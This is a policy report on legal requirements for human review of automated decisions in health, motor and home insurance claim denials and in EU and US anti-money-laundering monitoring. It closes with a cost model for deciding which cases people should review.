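| Indiana, HB 1271 | Downcoding | Health care professional | Not specified for AI | 1 July 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 3114 | Downcoding | A person | Detailed notice and an appeal process | 1 January 2028 |

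Downcoding means paying a provider for a cheaper treatment than the one billed. Illinois also has an older law under which only a clinical peer can deny care as medically unnecessary. RISE counts Connecticut among the states with earlier laws. In September 2026, Connecticut announced further rules for its state employee health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

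Summaries of these laws often blur the differences between them. The Kansas researchers say California's law bans AI as the "sole means" of denying care, but the statute has no such qualification. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* says Texas prohibits automated denials "without human oversight". The Texas statute is stricter, prohibiting software from making a denial "wholly or partly".

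Several bills failed, including one in New Hampshire and Louisiana's SB 246, which the state's Senate withdrew on 28 May 2026. SB 246 would have gone further than any law in the table. The status of an Oklahoma bill is unclear. In July the National Law Review still described it as pending, but Manatt Health's list of legislatures still in session did not include Oklahoma's.

### Patients whom the state laws don't protect

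*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, identifies two large gaps. First, almost all the state laws concern medical necessity and may not cover administrative denials, such as a refusal because the plan excludes the treatment. Second, federal law generally exempts self-insured employer plans, in which the employer pays claims itself, from state insurance rules. Most US workers with employer coverage are in such plans.

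Those workers have a federal right to a "full and fair" review of their claims, but regulators have not explained what this means when software reviews them. The US Department of Labor sued one large claims administrator for allegedly denying claims automatically and in bulk without judging each patient's medical need. The case was settled with a fund for affected patients, so no court defined the standard.

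Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reports that executives of large health insurers, questioned by a congressional committee in early 2026, either denied using the most advanced technology to refuse care or avoided the question. Outsiders cannot easily verify these statements, which may not cover the simpler software insurers have used for years.

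### Medicare Advantage and the Lokken lawsuit

Medicare Advantage plans are the private version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Since January 2024, federal rules have required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a denial.

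The best-known lawsuit about such denials is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare used an AI model to override doctors' judgements about how much care elderly patients needed after leaving hospital. The company says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare knew the model had a 90% error rate. They base that figure on denials that patients appealed, and they also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, fewer than two of every 1,000 denials were reversed on appeal, and the error rate among denials that no one appealed is unknown. The claim has still influenced legislation. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Representative Hillary Cassel, who sponsored a Florida bill on claims, cited reports that most of United's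 AI-assisted denials contained errors.

In February 2025, the court let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed and dismissed others. The contract claim depends largely on whether UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that clinicians would make these decisions. The court also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeal process first, because the delay could cause irreparable harm. It has not decided whether using the model led to wrongful denials of care. In May 2026, KFF said the lawsuits over denial algorithms were still moving through the courts.

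### The review rule in Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, but a federal pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) now tests it in six states. Since 1 January 2026, technology companies have used AI to review requests for selected treatments. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced in June 2025 that licensed clinicians would make any final decision that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules.

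The work is divided as it is in the state laws, but the companies receive a quality-adjusted share of the money their refusals save. The reviewers may be qualified and have the authority to approve a request, but their employer earns more when they refuse it. None of the state laws in the table addresses this kind of pressure either.

Manatt Health reports that Vertix Health, which handles WISeR requests in Washington, failed to meet the 72-hour deadline for decisions. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. A Democratic attempt to repeal the pilot failed in the Senate on 16 July. The House Appropriations Committee has voted to block its funding for 2027, but as of Manatt's summer update neither chamber had passed the spending bill.

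### Property, motor and workers' compensation claims

None of the laws in the table requires a person to decide a motor or home insurance claim. Both types of insurance fall under general rules on fair claims handling and, in about half the states, the NAIC's guidance on governing AI. The work also differs from that on health insurance claims, because motor and home claims depend on the facts of the loss and the policy terms, not on whether a patient needs a treatment.

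Florida's HB 527 would have applied one rule to almost all of these claims. The final text, the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), covered most insurers, workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organisations. It allowed AI to recommend an approval, a denial or a reduced payment. But a "qualified human professional" had to make any decision to deny a claim, in whole or in part, or to reduce the payment. If AI had helped to process the claim, this person first had to:

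- analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI system;
- check the accuracy of the system's output;
- determine that the claim was not payable or that the payment should be lower.

The insurer had to record who made the decision, when, and on what basis, including anything the AI system supplied. Exact times would make it easy to spot the batch signing alleged at Cigna. The denial letter had to include contact details and a code identifying the reviewer, along with a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the decision.

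The bill required less expertise of the reviewer than the health insurance laws do. Anyone with legal authority to adjust or deny the claim would have qualified, so a health maintenance organisation could have satisfied this bill without using a clinician.

The definition of the software also narrowed. The December version covered algorithms, defined as mathematical processes that follow fixed rules, according to the Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025). The final text mentioned only AI and machine learning systems. Its definition of AI was broad, but an insurer with simple code-matching software could more easily have argued that the bill did not apply.

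Industry groups opposed the bill. WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025) reports that they were concerned it would slow the resolution of claims and believed existing law already requires fair treatment. Associated Industries of Florida, a business group, objected to the extra paperwork and manual review in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026), and warned of higher costs for businesses. Groups representing hospitals and doctors, who submit many of the claims, supported the bill. The state's insurance commissioner wanted disclosure, audits and a knowledgeable "human in the loop", but left the legislature to decide whether to adopt a stricter rule.

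The concern about delay is stronger for reduced payments, which are common in motor and home insurance, than for claims paid in full, which the bill let software approve. The staff analysis called the cost to insurers "indeterminate", and neither side estimated how many claims would need a review.

The Florida House passed HB 527 by 108 votes to none on 5 March 2026. Eight days later the bill died in the Senate's Rules Committee, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026).

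### Why review denials and not approvals

The argument for treating denials differently has three premises. There is mixed evidence that a wrong denial hurts the claimant more than a wrong payment hurts the insurer, good evidence that few claimants appeal, and little evidence that reviewers catch some of the wrong denials.

A patient wrongly refused a $2,000 scan may have to go without it, while an insurer that pays for an unnecessary scan can spread the cost across all its customers. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey about prior authorisation in general, not AI, 93% of doctors reported delays in care and 94% reported harm to patients' clinical outcomes. Doctors have an interest in fewer controls, however, and the Kansas researchers also cite a federal advisory commission's finding that, in some studies, prior authorisation reduced costs without reducing the quality of care.

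A mistaken payment can do more damage than a mistaken denial. For example, paying $200,000 for a house that its owner set on fire does more damage than wrongly refusing a $300 windscreen claim. But insurers, like lenders, have less financial reason to look for mistaken denials than for mistaken payments, so a legal requirement for human review is more useful for denials even when the amounts are similar.

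KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) found that insurers denied 19% of in-network claims under individual health plans sold through the federal website. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, and insurers reversed 44% of the appealed denials.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (KFF, 2025) reports that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of denied prior authorisation requests in Medicare Advantage in 2023 and won at least partly in 81.7% of those appeals. For every 1,000 denials, there were about 117 appeals, 96 full or partial reversals and 883 unchallenged denials.

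These figures support the second premise, but they don't measure how many denials are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case and often send documents that the insurer had not seen. A better estimate comes from *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general. Experts examined a random sample of denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in June 2019, and 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 81.7%, but it still means many patients were wrongly refused care.

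Motor and home policyholders usually have no equivalent appeal process, so these rates can't simply be applied to them. They can instead complain to the regulator, use an appraisal clause in the policy or sue.

**Whether reviewers catch wrong denials.** High reversal rates show that a second look at a case, often with new evidence, changes many results. A clinician who reviews the original file before the denial goes out doesn't have that new evidence. In 2019, federal rules already required a suitable health professional to review Medicare Advantage denials based on medical necessity, so the 13% in the inspector general's result were mistakes that remained after that review. Nobody knows how many other wrong denials the reviewers had stopped, and none of the laws in the table requires insurers to measure this.

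The case for reviewing denials rather than approvals also depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose software proposes 900 approvals, 18 of them wrong, and 100 denials, 13 of them wrong. Each review takes 12 minutes, and reviewers catch half the mistakes. Checking the denials takes 20 hours and corrects six or seven mistakes, or about one every three hours. Checking the approvals takes 180 hours and corrects nine, or one every 20 hours. If only two of the denials were wrong, both kinds of review would take 20 hours per correction, and the only reason to favor reviewing denials would be that a wrong denial does more harm.

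Leaving approvals to software is also risky because providers now use AI to write records and choose billing codes that pay more. An insurer's software could approve a claim that the provider's software had inflated, without anyone reading it. On the provider's side, Indiana requires a person to review claims prepared with AI. Insurers could look for inflated claims by checking a sample of approvals, which would take less work than reviewing every one.

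### Four hard cases

An insurer can reduce or delay a payment without calling its decision a denial. Small differences in the wording then determine whether a person must review the decision.

**Partial payment.** If a doctor requests 20 physiotherapy sessions and the plan approves only 10 as medically necessary, the plan has modified the request, so California requires a clinician to decide. Washington prohibits insurers from using AI alone to modify care, and lets patients appeal if the insurer authorises a less intensive service. These rules cover downcoding after treatment less clearly, so Indiana and Illinois passed specific laws on it. The Illinois law lets automated tools flag a claim, but a person must make or review the downcoding decision, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

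HB 527 would have covered reduced payments on motor claims, but it didn't define what counts as a reduction. If an image model values a repair at $3,000 and the insurer offers that amount before the garage quotes $4,500, the insurer could argue that it hasn't reduced the payment. This matters because motor insurers already use models much more to set settlement amounts than to deny claims.

**Repeated requests for documents.** California's law is the most useful when software keeps asking for records until the patient gives up. A plan may request only information it reasonably needs, and if it misses its deadline, it must explain in writing what is missing and when it expects to decide. The law's ban on software delaying care also applies if the delay is based on medical necessity. Florida's HB 527 required a person only for denials and reductions, so an insurer could have let software ask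 for documents indefinitely, subject to the state's general rules on handling claims.

When a fraud flag freezes a claim, most of the health insurance laws probably don't require a clinician to review the freeze, because a suspicion of fraud is not a judgement about medical necessity. Texas explicitly allows AI for detecting fraud. Washington's ban on AI as the sole means of delaying care is not limited to medical necessity, so it could apply to a frozen prior authorisation request. HB 527 would have required a person to be involved only once the insurer decided to refuse or reduce payment. A fraud investigator is a more suitable reviewer than a doctor in these cases, but the freeze also needs a deadline, because an indefinite freeze has the same effect as a denial.

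**A denial for a missing form.** This denial can be wrong even though it looks like the easiest to automate. The form may be in the file under the wrong name, or the software may have failed to read it. The medical-necessity laws usually don't cover such a denial, although Washington's broader sentence about AI as the sole means may. HB 527 would have covered it because the bill applied to every denial. The gap in the medical-necessity laws is large, since insurers attributed only about 6% of in-network denials to medical necessity and 18% to administrative reasons in KFF's 2023 figures for individual plans.

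A doctor doesn't need to review a denial if the only question is whether a document arrived. An administrative employee could look for the form and call the provider at much lower cost. Requiring a physician for every denial would waste clinical time on paperwork, but a law that covers only medical necessity leaves most denials without a required review.

### "Not the sole basis" and "decided by a person"

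Nebraska, Iowa and several other states prohibit AI from being the sole basis for a denial. California instead requires a qualified person to make the decision. Many laws combine both requirements, and Utah adds that the person must use independent judgement. The table shows how each wording would apply on its own.

| How the insurer denies the claim | AI is not the sole basis | A qualified person decides | A qualified person decides independently |
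|---|---|---|---|
| A model denies it and nobody looks | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A model and a fixed software rule both indicate denial, and nobody looks | Arguably allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A clerk without medical training confirms the model's result | Arguably allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A doctor signs without opening the file | Arguably allowed | Arguably allowed | Prohibited |
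| A doctor reads the file but defers to the model's draft | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited, but hard to prove |

"Not the sole basis" is the weakest wording because almost any additional input might satisfy it. Under "decided by a person", adding a clerk or a second piece of software isn't enough, but a doctor who only signs could still satisfy the rule unless it includes a further requirement. California and Washington add one by listing the evidence that the clinician must consider. Georgia requires a clinical peer to participate in the review and prohibits AI from overriding that person's judgement, but the peer could still agree with every output. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) notes that an Oklahoma proposal would have required human review without necessarily requiring independent judgement.

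Whether a rule applies can also depend on how it defines AI. California's law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". Washington's law defines AI as machine learning, which would exclude a fixed list of codes. But a separate sentence in the law, on algorithms, requires human review before such a list can lead to a denial based on medical necessity.

The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 246* (2026), which failed, would have required a licensed physician who had personally reviewed the medical record to sign every denial. If AI had "materially contributed" to a denial, the bill would have presumed the denial invalid unless the insurer could show that documented clinical judgement had led to the same result without relying on the software.

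That approach would catch doctors who defer to a draft, but it would also affect careful reviewers, because a doctor who has seen the model's recommendation can't easily prove that it made no difference. An insurer's safest response would be to hide the model's output until the doctor has recorded a decision, as in a hidden-output test. The insurer would lose some of the time the model saves but would have better evidence that the doctor made the decision.

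## When review is required in anti-money-laundering work

The state laws on health insurance require a person to make any decision to deny a request, but mostly let software approve requests. The EU's new anti-money-laundering law will require human intervention even when the decision favours the customer, but only at certain steps, which do not include closing an alert or deciding whether to report a customer to the authorities.

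### Article 76(5) of the EU Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), usually called the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, is in force but applies from 10 July 2027. It will replace national rules that differ from country to country. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) lets firms make decisions that result from automated processes or AI, on three conditions:

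1. The systems use only data that the firm obtained under the Regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, which means checking who customers are and what they use their accounts for.
2. Certain decisions are subject to "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to accept, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to raise or lower the level of due diligence.
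3. The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

Under the first condition, a bank's model can use identity documents, the customer's stated source of income and the account's payment history, because monitoring the account is part of due diligence. A marketing profile bought from a data broker would not qualify. Article 76 also prohibits commercial use of personal data processed under the Regulation, so a bank can't use a customer's money-laundering score to set the interest rate on a loan.

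The second condition covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only when a decision rests solely on automated processing. Article 76(5) covers decisions "resulting from" automated processes, so it still applies when a bank employee merely signs off on the decision. It also refers to customers in general, while the GDPR protects only individuals. A restaurant run as a company could therefore demand an explanation when a bank's software leads to the closure of its account.

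Including acceptances could create a lot of work. Suppose an online bank opens 10,000 accounts a month and its software now approves most of them. If an employee spent five minutes reviewing each account, the bank would need about 830 hours a month.

Article 76 requires "any decision" on the list to be subject to human intervention that ensures the accuracy of "such a decision", which suggests that a person must review each one. A bank that wants to spend less on review might argue that checking a sample of new accounts each week is enough, since the article doesn't define meaningful human intervention. The article also doesn't specify when the intervention must happen, so it is unclear whether the review has to come before the account opens. The ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement are a useful guide, but they interpret UK law and don't bind EU authorities.

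### What the list leaves out

The Regulation obliges firms to monitor their customers' transactions, but Article 76(5) does not require a person to look at an alert before the software closes it, or to decide whether the facts justify a report. IAPP's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* discusses these rules under the heading "Automated processing requires human oversight", which is broader than the actual requirement.

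Article 76(5) also leaves out most blocked payments. The payments it covers are occasional transactions, which take place outside a continuing relationship, such as when someone without an account sends cash abroad. If a bank's software blocks a payment by an existing account holder, the article doesn't require a person to review the block. Article 22 of the GDPR may require a review if the customer is an individual and the block affects them significantly, for example by stopping a rent payment.

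Closing an alert automatically is not on the list of decisions that require human intervention if the software only marks the alert as resolved. But a person has to intervene if the software also lowers the customer's risk rating and the bank then checks that customer less often, because the bank has reduced its due diligence. A bank that wants to close alerts automatically should therefore make sure that closing an alert can't by itself change a customer's rating.

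### AMLA's draft guidelines and the AI Act

The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, is writing guidelines on how firms should monitor customers. AMLA (2026) consulted on a draft from 3 June to 3 September, and the final version was expected in the last quarter of the year, according to PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* (2026). According to LexBlog (2026), the draft allows manual, automated and semi-automated monitoring, and sets expectations for how firms test their systems and how they assess and escalate what the systems find.

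Zyphe, a compliance software vendor, quotes the draft as allowing AI with "effective human oversight, where needed". If the final guidelines keep "where needed", firms will have considerable room to decide that low-scoring alerts don't need an analyst. National supervisors may expect more, but usually of managers rather than case reviewers. For example, the Central Bank of Ireland wants meaningful oversight of automation by senior management, according to *Automating financial crime compliance* by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

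Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, told AMLA that the draft should have banned automated means of detecting crime. It objects to the "privatisation of crime-fighting" and cites serious abuses in the Netherlands that the country's human rights institute criticised. A complete ban is hard to reconcile with the duty to monitor, because no bank could read millions of payments by hand. But the group is right that the rules concentrate on catching criminals and give less attention to customers who are wrongly suspected.

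The AI Act does little to fill these gaps. Its high-risk list excludes systems that detect financial fraud and doesn't mention banks' monitoring for money laundering. The Act's human oversight requirements will therefore not apply to an ordinary alert model, even after December 2027.

One of the Act's prohibitions could still apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The European Commission's guidelines indicate that this ban can cover a bank that assesses customers as anti-money-laundering law requires. The ban does not cover AI that supports a person's assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A model that flags a customer because of age, nationality and postcode would be much harder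 to defend than one that flags eleven cash deposits just below the reporting limit, because the deposits are facts about transactions.

### Who must decide whether to file a report

In the EU, the Regulation makes a firm's compliance officer responsible for reporting suspicions to the authorities, but it does not explicitly require the officer to judge each case.

UK law is clearer. Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a firm must appoint an individual as its nominated officer. When an employee reports a suspicion internally, the officer must consider it alongside other available information and decide whether there are grounds for suspicion. This duty begins only with an internal report, so it doesn't cover alerts that software closes before any employee sees them.

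In the United States, no federal rule expressly requires a person to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The SAR rule for banks requires the bank itself to file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that transactions totalling at least $5,000 involve crime or an attempt to evade reporting. The bank normally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts. Management must tell the board about the reports the bank files, but the rule doesn't specify who should make the filing decision.

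Whether a bank "has reason to suspect" something depends on the facts it holds, not on whether anyone suspected it. If the bank's records show a clear pattern of evasion and the software closes the alert, the bank may have broken the rule even though nobody read the file.

In the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, Congress also told the Treasury to set up streamlined processes, including automated ones, for filing simple kinds of report. Federal examiners look mainly at whether a bank has a sound process for deciding whether to file. Under their manual, they should not criticise a bank that followed its process and chose not to file, unless the failure to file was significant or in bad faith.

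New York comes closest to requiring human review. Its transaction monitoring rule, Part 504, applies to state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks and money transmitters. It requires them to have written protocols that identify the "individuals responsible" for deciding which alerts lead to a filing. A bank could perhaps comply by naming a manager who approves the software's rules, but the more natural reading is that a person decides which reports to file.

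Outside New York, banks that leave the final decision to an officer or committee do so largely because of their own policies and what examiners expect. A bank could change its policy without a new federal law.

### FinCEN's 2026 proposal

In April 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, proposed rewriting the requirements for anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN (2026) encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI, but does not require any particular technology and accepts that these tools may not suit smaller institutions. Banks that experiment responsibly would face no extra enforcement risk solely for using new tools.

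The proposal treats the design of a bank's programme separately from its operation. If the design is sound, FinCEN would generally act only on a "significant or systemic failure" in running the programme, not on isolated or technical mistakes. Bank supervisors acting for FinCEN would usually have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action.

Using AI could also count in a bank's favour. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the use of innovative tools such as AI among the things FinCEN's director would consider before acting against a bank. But under the proposal itself, these tools should produce "demonstrable outputs" that show the programme works. A bank that bought an alert model but never tested it would have little evidence of this.

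Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) described this as still a proposal on 26 October, and no final rule had appeared by early December. The other banking agencies proposed matching requirements in April, and the Federal Reserve did so in July. FinCEN suggests giving firms 12 months to comply once it issues a final rule.

Banks have long complained that they spend too much time on alerts and reports of little value. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 SARs in a year, and law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. The survey is old, and the 4% probably understates how useful the reports are, because officers can use a report without contacting the bank. Still, the low follow-up rate helps explain why banks want software to close more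 alerts.

In earlier consultations, commenters also worried that examiners would hold anti-money-laundering models to the standards in the banking agencies' guidance on model risk. FinCEN shares some of these concerns and says the standards may be too burdensome and poorly suited to detecting crime. But loosening them would remove one independent check on models that filter out alerts before anyone reads them.

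In a letter of 9 June, two Republican members of Congress, French Hill and Warren Davidson, urged FinCEN to finalise the rule. They said compliance costs an estimated $59 billion a year and produces tens of millions of low-value filings, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). They also complained that regulators discourage AI by making banks run "parallel processes", which removes the commercial reason for using it.

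Having analysts repeat all the software's work for a few months is one of the best ways to find out what the software misses. The bank would save nothing if this continued indefinitely, but it can keep most of the savings by having analysts repeat only a small share of the work after that.

The higher threshold for enforcement has a similar weakness. FinCEN says action could be justified if, for example, a monitoring system fails to capture "material volumes or types of transactions." Whether a bank's mistakes are isolated or systemic depends on how many there are, and a bank that never re-examines its closed alerts cannot know the number.

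### From a closed alert to a closed account

Suppose an EU bank sees a suspicious pattern like the US restaurant's eleven cash deposits in the earlier example. The table shows what review the law requires at four steps.

| Step | EU, from 10 July 2027 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a low-risk alert | No review of each alert, unless closing it also lowers the level of checks | No review of each alert |
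| Escalating an alert | Human intervention if the bank raises the level of checks | No review of each escalation |
| Filing a report | Compliance officer responsible; no explicit review of each report | No named reviewer under federal law; New York requires firms to identify who decides |
| Closing an account | Meaningful human intervention, an explanation and a chance to challenge | No general federal requirement for a person to decide |

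Suppose the model gives the alert a low score because restaurants often handle cash, and the software closes it. If the restaurant's owner is laundering money for a gang that defrauds pensioners, the mistake harms the gang's victims, who probably don't know that the bank or the alert exists. The owner benefits from the mistake and will not complain. The bank could face a penalty years later if the police uncover the scheme, but nothing in its own records shows the mistake.

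If the software instead escalates an alert about an honest restaurant, an investigator will probably discover the mistake. The investigation takes the bank an hour or two of work, and it may burden the owner more if the bank delays payments or asks for months of receipts. The owner is likely to notice those requests, but not an investigation that uses only the bank's records. In the EU, the bank needs meaningful human intervention before or when it steps up its checks, but not to move the alert to another queue.

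**Filing a report.** An unjustified report puts an innocent owner under suspicion and may stay for years in a database that the authorities search. The owner can't contest it, because US law forbids the bank to reveal a SAR and the EU's right to challenge decisions doesn't cover reports. US law also broadly protects banks from customer lawsuits over reports. The authorities might spot an unjustified report, but they rarely tell the bank. Since nobody outside the process can correct the mistake, the argument for sign-off is stronger here than for many loan refusals, where the applicant can object.

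The opposite mistake, failing to report a launderer, is as hard to notice as a wrongly closed alert. It is the one that supervisors punish, so an officer who is unsure has a reason to file a report. Human sign-off won't necessarily reduce unjustified reports if the person signing mainly fears missing a launderer.

When a bank closes an honest restaurant's account, the owner notices immediately and has good reason to complain, because the restaurant might be unable to pay staff or take card payments. From July 2027, EU customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the closure. But if the bank has also filed a suspicious activity report, it has to explain the closure without revealing the report, so the explanation may omit the main reason.

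In the UK, if software alone closes an individual's account, that person can ask for human intervention under Article 22C of the UK GDPR. US customers have no equivalent right, even under Colorado's new law. FinCEN's proposal encourages banks to judge customers case by case and avoid closing the accounts of whole groups, but it doesn't require a person to make each decision.

US banks can say more to customers than they sometimes assume. On 2 September 2026, FinCEN and the banking agencies issued a joint statement on what SAR confidentiality covers. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may tell a customer that a closure, restriction or delay may relate to suspected fraud, and ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money. The bank could therefore ask the restaurant's owner about the deposits before closing the account, and might learn that the owner visits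 the bank after every busy evening because the restaurant has no safe.

### Why only sample checks reveal wrongly closed alerts

When an AI system wrongly closes an alert without human review, nobody complains, because neither the customer nor the victims know about the alert, and the authorities see only the reports that banks send them. The override rate also misses the error, because no reviewer saw the alert. Firms hear about at least some of their mistakes in other decisions, because borrowers and patients who are refused, and customers who lose an account, can object.

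An outside event, such as a police inquiry or a report from another bank, may expose the mistake. Such events are rare, slow, and more likely to involve large schemes, so they can't show how often the software is wrong. To find that out, the bank needs analysts to investigate a random sample of closed alerts.

Suppose the software closes 50,000 alerts a year. Analysts re-examine 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and conclude that five should have gone to an investigator. That is 0.5% of the sample, which suggests about 250 wrongly closed alerts a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80 to 580. If each check takes ten minutes, reviewing the sample takes about 167 hours, while reviewing every alert would take more than 8,300. Even if the analysts found no mistakes, the software could still be wrongly closing up to about 150 alerts a year.

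As in a hidden-output test, the bank should mix the sampled alerts into the ordinary queue and hide the scores. Even then, the result shows only how often analysts disagree with the software. Analysts also miss suspicious activity, and a decision to escalate doesn't prove a crime took place.

Sampling also helps keep the model from reinforcing its own mistakes. Many alert models train on the outcomes of past alerts. If the bank records every automatic closure as harmless, the next version of the model will learn that alerts like the restaurant's are safe and will close more of them. The sampled alerts give the model some outcomes that it did not determine.

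The rules encourage this kind of check without clearly requiring it. US banks must have their programmes tested by people independent of the anti-money-laundering function, and New York's rule calls for end-to-end testing of the monitoring system. Under AMLA's draft, firms are expected to test theirs too. None of these provisions sets a number of closed alerts to re-examine, and an auditor could test whether the software follows its rules without checking whether the closures were right. In October 2025, FinCEN told US banks that they need not document a decision not to file a SAR, so a bank that wants to sample its closures later must choose to keep the records.

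A sample of closed alerts can't reveal suspicious transactions that never triggered an alert. To look for those, banks can sample activity just below their alert thresholds, such as three large cash deposits to an account in a month when an alert requires four. If analysts find many of these cases deserve investigation, the threshold is too high.

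## Choosing which further cases a person should review

When the law does not require a person to review a case, the firm decides whether someone should. A lender may send only borderline applications to an underwriter, and a bank may have analysts check some of the alerts its software would otherwise close. A review is worthwhile if the errors it corrects would have cost more than the reviewer's time and any new mistakes the reviewer makes.

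### The net value of a review

As a formula, the net value of reviewing a case is

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *s* × *M* − *c*

where *p* is the chance that the model's output is wrong, *d* is the detection rate, *L* is the loss that a correction avoids, *s* is the chance that the reviewer spoils a right output, *M* is the loss from spoiling it, and *c* is the cost of the review.

Suppose the software's output on an insurance claim has a 4% chance of being wrong. The reviewer catches half of such errors, each of which would cost $3,000, but also changes 1% of correct outputs to wrong ones, at a cost of $1,000 each. The review itself costs $20. The expected saving from caught errors is $60 and the expected loss from new ones is $9.60, so the review's net value is $60 − $9.60 − $20 = $30.40.

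If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, the first term falls from $60 to $12 and the net value is −$17.60. In 1,000 such claims, the software gets 40 wrong. The reviewer corrects four of these but changes about ten correct outputs to wrong ones. The insurer spends $20,000 on review and ends up with more wrong decisions than if it had used the software alone. With these figures, a review breaks even at a detection rate of about 25%.

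A review by a weak reviewer can therefore be worthless even when the law requires it. Making the review cheaper may not help, since at $5 a claim the weak reviewer still loses the insurer $2.60 each time. Spending more might work better. If twice the time raised the cost to $40 and the detection rate to 50%, each review would be worth $10.40. Firms have little reason to pay for this better review if a rule requires only a signature. They would have more reason if they also had to measure their detection rate, for example by planting known errors. The formula omits one possible benefit of compulsory review, that a firm may take more care over a model if a doctor or underwriter has to sign its results.

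The answer also depends on whose losses *L* includes. *L* has to include the customer's loss, because a lender that counts only its own losses will put *L* close to zero for a good borrower it wrongly refuses, and will conclude that refusals never need a review. The customer's loss is often hard to price. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends money estimates only where evidence supports them, and ranked severity classes otherwise.

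Lonkar's theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements gives a rule similar to the formula above. Under this rule, a person reviews a field only if the chance that it is right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that the field is still wrong after review, either because the reviewer missed an error or because the reviewer introduced one. The rule therefore gives the same answer as the formula when *M* equals *L*.

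### Thresholds on model confidence

When the average error rate is 4%, the rate for individual claims can still vary widely. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 claims each have a 1% chance of error and the other 100 each have a 31% chance. With the better reviewer, each review loses $14.90 on average in the large group and gains $438.10 on average in the small one. Reviewing all the claims is worth $30,400, but reviewing only the 100 higher-risk claims is worth $43,810.

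Firms usually try to find the risky group by setting a threshold on the model's confidence, its own estimate of the chance that it is right, and sending cases below the threshold to a person. In this example, the better reviewer breaks even when the chance of error is about 2%, so the threshold should be 98%. For the weak reviewer it should be about 90%, because someone who catches few errors is worth using only where errors are common.

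A single threshold is rarely enough to decide which further cases a person should review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that, with a fixed review budget, the best cases to review are those the model scores nearest to 50%. This result assumes that reviewers are perfect and that the aim is to get the most decisions right, but in finance a wrong denial and a wrong approval usually cost different amounts.

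*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example using a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The paper treats missing a warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do one review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing when its chance of error is above 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" when it is above 33%. An insurer could set separate thresholds for denials and approvals in the same way.

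The confidence percentage means little until the firm has checked how often the model is right at each level of confidence. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a study of factory inspection, a 90% threshold sent 237 of 270 test images to people to catch two errors. Both errors were among the 14 images below 60%, so a 60% threshold would have caught them with 14 reviews, although the researchers could only know this after the test. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which describes software that detects AI-written peer reviews, reports a much better result from an 80% threshold. There, 79% of cases needed no human review, and the software classified 94.7% of those correctly.

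### When a confident model is wrong

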